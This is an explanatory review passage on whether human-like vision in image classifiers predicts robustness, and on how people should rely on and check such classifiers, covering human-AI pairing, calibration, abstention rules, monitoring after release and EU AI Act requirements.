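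Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that more accurate networks are not always better models of biological vision. As networks improved to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the best of them also became better at predicting the responses of neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, but beyond that point the predictions got worse. A second set of recordings and the ClickMe maps showed similar reversals. EVA-02, which beats people on a relabelled version of ImageNet, predicted the second set of recordings no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

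Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't measure robustness, but Linsley and colleagues report similar reversals when they rank networks by accuracy on harder versions of ImageNet. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks must become more brain-like to handle difficult images. Networks aren't necessarily becoming less human-like in every way, since CLIP's errors were more human-like than those of most smaller models. An earlier commentary, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023), attributed the growing mismatch more to training data and objectives than to architecture, because harmonisation could reduce it without changing the architecture.

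### Which likeness goes with which robustness

| Likeness to people or primates | Robustness that went with it | Where the link was missing or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity judgements | New subtypes of a category; ImageNet-A | Corruptions and renditions, for SigLIP |
| Regions used | Adversarial changes, after harmonisation | Tolerance rose as the match fell across 283 networks |
| Errors and other behaviour | Sketches, silhouettes and blur | Stronger adversarial attacks |
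| Brain responses | Noise and most corruptions, after blur training | Harder versions of ImageNet, among the most accurate networks |
| Straight paths through video | Adversarial attacks | Corruptions and small shifts |

The successful interventions mostly helped with image changes related to what the networks learned from them. Odd-one-out judgements contain information about which objects belong together, so they can help a network recognise a new breed as a dog, but they contain almost no information about how snow or sensor noise alters a photograph. Blur training makes a network rely less on fine detail, which helps against noise but teaches it nothing new about how objects are related. "Human-like" is therefore too broad a description to predict robustness, and researchers who claim that one leads to the other need to specify how the model resembles humans and which image changes they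 mean.

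## What the differences imply for relying on image classifiers

A classifier doesn't have to see as people do to be useful, as long as the people who rely on it know when to believe it. The differences between human and machine vision may make that harder to judge. The argument for caution goes like this:

1. A classifier's test accuracy is a reason to trust it only where the images in use resemble those in the test.
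2. On other images, people guess when a classifier will fail by thinking about what they would find hard themselves.
3. Classifiers fail on different images from people.
4. Therefore, people who use or supervise classifiers will misjudge when to rely on them.

Good evidence supports the first three claims, though each needs some qualification. Whether the conclusion holds depends largely on how people and classifiers work together.

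### When test accuracy carries over

In the storefront study, moving from North America to France roughly doubled a classifier's error rate. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues showed that a medical classifier can have a similar problem despite a good test score. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They then measured how often it gave a higher score to an X-ray with pneumonia than to one without, where guessing would give 0.5. The proportion was 0.931 for new X-rays from the same two institutions but only 0.815 for X-rays from Indiana.

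Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34%) than in the others (1%), and a network could identify almost perfectly which institution an X-ray came from. Ranking the X-rays by institution alone would have scored 0.861. A single score for both institutions' X-rays concealed this shortcut learning. Scoring the network on each institution's X-rays separately would have been more informative, because recognising the institution would not have helped it. A radiologist might also suspect pneumonia more readily in a hospital where it is common, but would not diagnose it from the look of that hospital's X-rays. The network was a research model, and the study didn't compare it with radiologists on the same images.

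Accuracy on an ordinary test usually predicts which of two models will do better on new photographs. It can therefore help a buyer choose between models, even if it is a poor guide to how often the chosen model will be wrong.

### How people guess what a classifier will get wrong

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, report that people tend to assume an AI system reaches its decisions the way they do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result outside vision. When people predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems, their average predictions were closer to people's actual choices than to GPT-4o's.

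People also expect a system's abilities to be correlated. In the experiments in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), they kept this expectation even after seeing evidence against it. Someone who has watched a classifier label sketches correctly may therefore expect it to recognize objects from unusual viewpoints, although robustness to one kind of change often doesn't predict robustness to another.

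Mistakes can also mislead people. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people lowered their opinion of a system's accuracy more after an error on an "easy" task than after one on a hard task. That makes sense if the same tasks are easy for the system and for people. But a network that mislabels an upside-down chair may still be much better than its user at recognising objects under a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

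Still, people can sometimes guess how a classifier will behave. Zhou and Firestone found that people could often pick a network's label for a strange image from a short list, although this depended heavily on the other labels listed. *When will AI misclassify* (2023) provides better evidence from five experiments with unaltered photographs that fool many classifiers. People could predict which photographs machines would get wrong, and often how. Many such photographs look odd to people too, so human difficulty is a useful clue, but it doesn't help identify photographs that look ordinary to people and still fool the classifier.

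### Images that only one side finds hard

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, added four levels of noise to 1,200 photographs from the usual 16 categories. They compared 28,997 answers from 145 people with those of five convolutional networks. For some images, all six viewers were right and highly confident, while at most one network was right. For others, at least four networks were right and at most one viewer was.

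The team also estimated the correlation between two observers' underlying confidence in each label. It was about 0.7 for two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, and about 0.4 for a person and a network. This agrees with the work on error consistency, which measures shared failures directly.

In medicine, a classifier's unfamiliar mistakes can be hard to notice. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a review of research on cancers that grow along nerves, notes that software can mistake smooth muscle or connective tissue for nerve. A program may make the same mistake on every similar slide, unlike a pathologist who errs through tiredness or oversight. If the program confidently reports that a slide is clear, the pathologist has no particular reason to look again.

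### Why different mistakes can be useful

The same difference can be an advantage when a person and a model are used together. Suppose each is right on 90% of images and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 81% of the images, both are wrong on 1%, and exactly one is right on the other 18%, where their disagreement is a sign of an error. If someone could always tell which one was right, the pair would reach 99% accuracy. Choosing correctly in three quarters of those cases would give 94.5%, and choosing at random would give 90%, no better than either alone.

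The more errors the two share, the less they can gain. In the table, both are 90% accurate and only their error consistency varies. The middle values are the ones given earlier for CLIP and a person (0.28) and for two people (0.43), which were measured on harder images.

| Error consistency | They disagree | Both are wrong | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.28 | 13.0% | 3.5% | 96.5% |
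| 0.43 | 10.3% | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |

A model that made exactly the same mistakes as people would therefore be a better model of human vision, but it would be less useful as a second opinion on a person's judgment. Steyvers and colleagues also point out this conflict.

They also worked out when a person and a network make a better pair than two people or two networks. In their model, a is how strongly the correct label stands out for an observer, σ is the amount of noise, and ρ is the correlation between two observers. The accuracy of a pair rises with a quantity r. For two people, it is

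r = (a_H / σ) × √(2 / (1 + ρ_HH))

and for a person and a network with equal noise, it is

r = (1 / σ) × √((a_H² + a_M² − 2 a_H a_M ρ_HM) / (1 − ρ_HM²))

The formula for two networks has the same form as the one for two people. Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.62 for two people, 0.71 for two networks and 0.33 for a person and a network. With these values, the mixed pair is the best of the three only if the network's signal is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as strong as the person's. If the person and the network were uncorrelated, the range would widen to 0.5–2.4 times.

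This matters now that the best networks are well ahead of people on some images. On LAION-C's Geometric Shapes, EVA-G scored 81% and the average student 34%, which in this model means EVA-G's signal was roughly twice as strong. Pairing EVA-G with a second network would then probably work better than pairing it with a person. On Mosaic, where EVA-G and the average student scored about the same, a person could still help.

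Within that range, combining people and networks does improve accuracy. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) reused the same images and answers but combined the answers with a simpler formula. On the noisiest images, where most of the networks beat people, adding a person to a team of one or two networks improved the team's accuracy every time.

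The two studies differ on whether including confidence helps. Steyvers and colleagues found that including the networks' confidence raised the accuracy of mixed pairs from 70.1% to 74.8% on the noisiest images. Including people's ratings of their confidence as low, medium or high raised it from 73.8% to 74.8%. Yáñez and colleagues found that their method did just as well without confidence scores, because the networks were nearly always very confident. Both studies used networks designed between 2012 and 2017, so neither shows how much a person would add to a current model.

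### When a person makes the final decision

In those studies, a formula combined answers that people and networks had given separately. In practice, a person usually sees the machine's answer before deciding, and the results are worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments on many kinds of task. People did better with AI than alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference in units of the typical spread of scores), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

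The combination gained when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46) and lost when the AI was (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. On the hotel reviews, people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave, so putting a person in charge isn't automatically a safeguard. The paper supports the conclusion of the argument for caution, but only for some tasks.

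Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn what the AI was bad at. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. The typical study had 30 trials, and only 10 of the papers included feedback on whether participants had been right.

Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With both, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), whereas with explanations but no feedback they did clearly worse (g = −0.31). The positive figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Still, an explanation is easier to use if you can find out whether it was any good. Feedback could therefore reasonably explain why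 Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from explanations, even though Folke and colleagues found that marking the important regions of an image, or showing similar examples, helped people catch a classifier's errors.

This suggests that workplaces should ask people for their own answer before showing them the classifier's. Otherwise the classifier's answer may influence theirs, making the two less likely to disagree when one is wrong.

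### Three cases from use

In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described how nurses in 11 Thai clinics used a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The classifier had been as accurate as specialists in earlier tests, but in its first six months at the clinics it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because the nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Patients with rejected images faced another appointment or a trip to a specialist. Nurses believed they could read some of these images themselves, so a person might have done better on part of the rejected group. A cautious system should reject images it can't grade reliably instead of risking a wrong label, but the clinics had to deal with the consequences.

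On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system made by the company Omnilert raised an alert about a 16-year-old student who was holding a crisp packet outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security staff looked at the same image, correctly saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal didn't know this and reported the alert to the school's police officer. Armed police then handcuffed and searched the student.

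The third case is less clear. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The cars that crashed were using Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which relies on cameras and does much more than classify images. People also crash in glare and fog, so four crashes without a comparison can't show that the software drove worse than a person. The regulator set out to examine whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond properly, which is a better question than whether it can see through fog.

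### Testing on the images expected in use

The most direct precaution is to test a classifier on the kinds of images it will be used on. For the pneumonia network, one set of X-rays from another hospital was enough to reveal the problem. Testing on artificially corrupted images is an easy first step, but it can't replace testing on real ones, since it didn't reveal many of the failures that Wei and colleagues found with rephotographed pictures.

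A test also has to include the people and equipment that will produce the images. Testing the retina classifier on a hospital's archive of good photographs would not have shown that a fifth of the clinics' new photographs were unusable.

### Confidence and its limits

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on about 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. Users can then set a confidence threshold and send images that fall below it to a person. But calibration is an average over a particular set of images, and a classifier calibrated on one hospital's X-rays may be badly overconfident on another's.

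A low calibration error can also be misleading. Borji's classifier was nearly certain of its labels for altered images that people mostly couldn't recognise, yet its calibration error was close to zero because the measure counts the original label as correct.

A second network was a better check. Borji made such images with ResNet-152, an ImageNet network, and a network of a different design gave the same label to only 10% of them. Comparing the two networks' labels would have caught most of these images, for the same reason that a person and a model can catch each other's mistakes. An attacker who knew about both networks could still try to fool them together.

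### Knowing when not to answer

A classifier that must choose from a fixed list needs an extra rule for declining to answer. *VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested seven such rules on 900 images. The classifiers had to recognise ten kinds of mammal, including tigers, zebras and humans. They were meant to label some images, such as a zebra crossing a road, and to decline to answer on others, including trucks, donkeys and a creature with an elephant's head and a zebra's body. A third group contained cropped or corrupted photographs, each judged by 134 people, and the target was the mix of answers those people gave.

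Lee and colleagues scored each classifier by the Hellinger distance between its probabilities and the human answers, which runs from 0 to 1. They chose it partly because it was supposed to take account of how a model spreads its doubt over the wrong answers. For an image with only one correct answer, it doesn't. If q is the probability the model gives to that answer, the distance is always

h = √(1 − √q)

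however the model divides the rest. A distance of 0.5 means a probability of about 56% for the correct answer.

The table compares two abstention rules on the same vision transformer, which was trained on ImageNet and then on the ten categories. Under the first rule, the model abstains when its scores are spread over several categories. Under the second, it abstains when the image's activations are far from those of every training image. Lower distances are better.

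| Images | Spread of scores | Distance from training images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Unusual backgrounds | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Other animals, objects and textures | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Composite creatures | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Closely related species | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Drawings and sculptures | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Cropped or corrupted | 0.26 | 0.45 |

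None of the rules did well on everything. The first worked quite well on trucks and textures but usually let the classifier label composite creatures and drawings. The second did better on the creatures and drawings but withheld labels from ordinary photographs much more often.

It is debatable whether a classifier should abstain on a drawing. VisAlign counts "zebra" as a mistake for a drawing of a zebra, whereas ImageNet-R counts it as correct. A wildlife camera should probably ignore a zebra printed on a T-shirt, but someone searching a picture library would want to find it. A developer has to decide how the classifier should treat such images before measuring abstention.

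The best rule also depends on how bad a mistake is. Lee and colleagues gave one point for each correct label or correct abstention and subtracted c points for each harmful wrong label. By their totals, the first rule led to 710 correct decisions and 174 harmful mistakes, while the second led to 639 correct decisions and 66 harmful mistakes. The second rule is therefore better when c is more than about two thirds.

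At the penalties Lee and colleagues used, 450 and 900 points per mistake, both rules scored far below zero. They take results like these as a sign that the systems aren't safe to deploy. But at 450 points, two mistakes cancel out a perfect performance on all the other images. The second rule's total stays positive as long as the penalty is below about 9.7 points per mistake. That rule may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but it is far too risky for cancer screening.

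Models whose answers were closer to the human ones also had higher reliability scores, and Lee and colleagues conclude that similarity to people can be used as a proxy for reliability. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because both scores come from comparing the same models with the same human answers on the same images.

### Checking after release

The images a classifier receives change after it goes into use, so someone has to keep checking its performance. Some warning signs can be noticed without knowing the correct labels. For example, the Thai clinics could tell from the number of rejected images that something was wrong, without waiting for a diagnosis.

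Measuring accuracy requires enough correctly labeled images. Suppose a hospital expects 95% accuracy and has experts check 200 randomly chosen images. Chance alone would typically move the result by about 1.5 percentage points, so a fall to 90% would probably show up. With 20 images, chance would typically move it by about 5 points, and the same fall could easily go unnoticed.

The sample also has to include images that the classifier labeled normal. If experts check only the images it flagged, they will never find the cancers it missed with high confidence. And if only 2% of patients have cancer, 200 random images will contain about four cases, so the hospital would need a much larger sample to estimate how many the classifier misses.

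### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union legally requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate and robust. These include AI in medical devices and some systems used in education or law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its life. Its instructions must state its accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must also resist deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for which the article suggests backup plans.

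*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares these duties with the terms that researchers use. In the law, "robustness" covers accidental problems, such as a hospital's switch to a new X-ray machine, while adversarial robustness falls mostly under cybersecurity. The duties apply to the whole system, not just the network, so a backup procedure or a human check can count towards them.

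The article sets no minimum accuracy, doesn't define "consistently", and doesn't specify which images a provider must use to measure accuracy. The pneumonia network's developers could have reported 0.931 or 0.815, and the choice would have given a hospital reading the instructions a very different impression. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, and under the law, providers who follow the approved standards will be presumed to comply.

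These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment postponing the high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to the Council of the European Union's *Timeline*. The amendment also allows the EU to limit how far the Act applies to a product, such as a medical device, if the law on that product already has similar requirements for AI.
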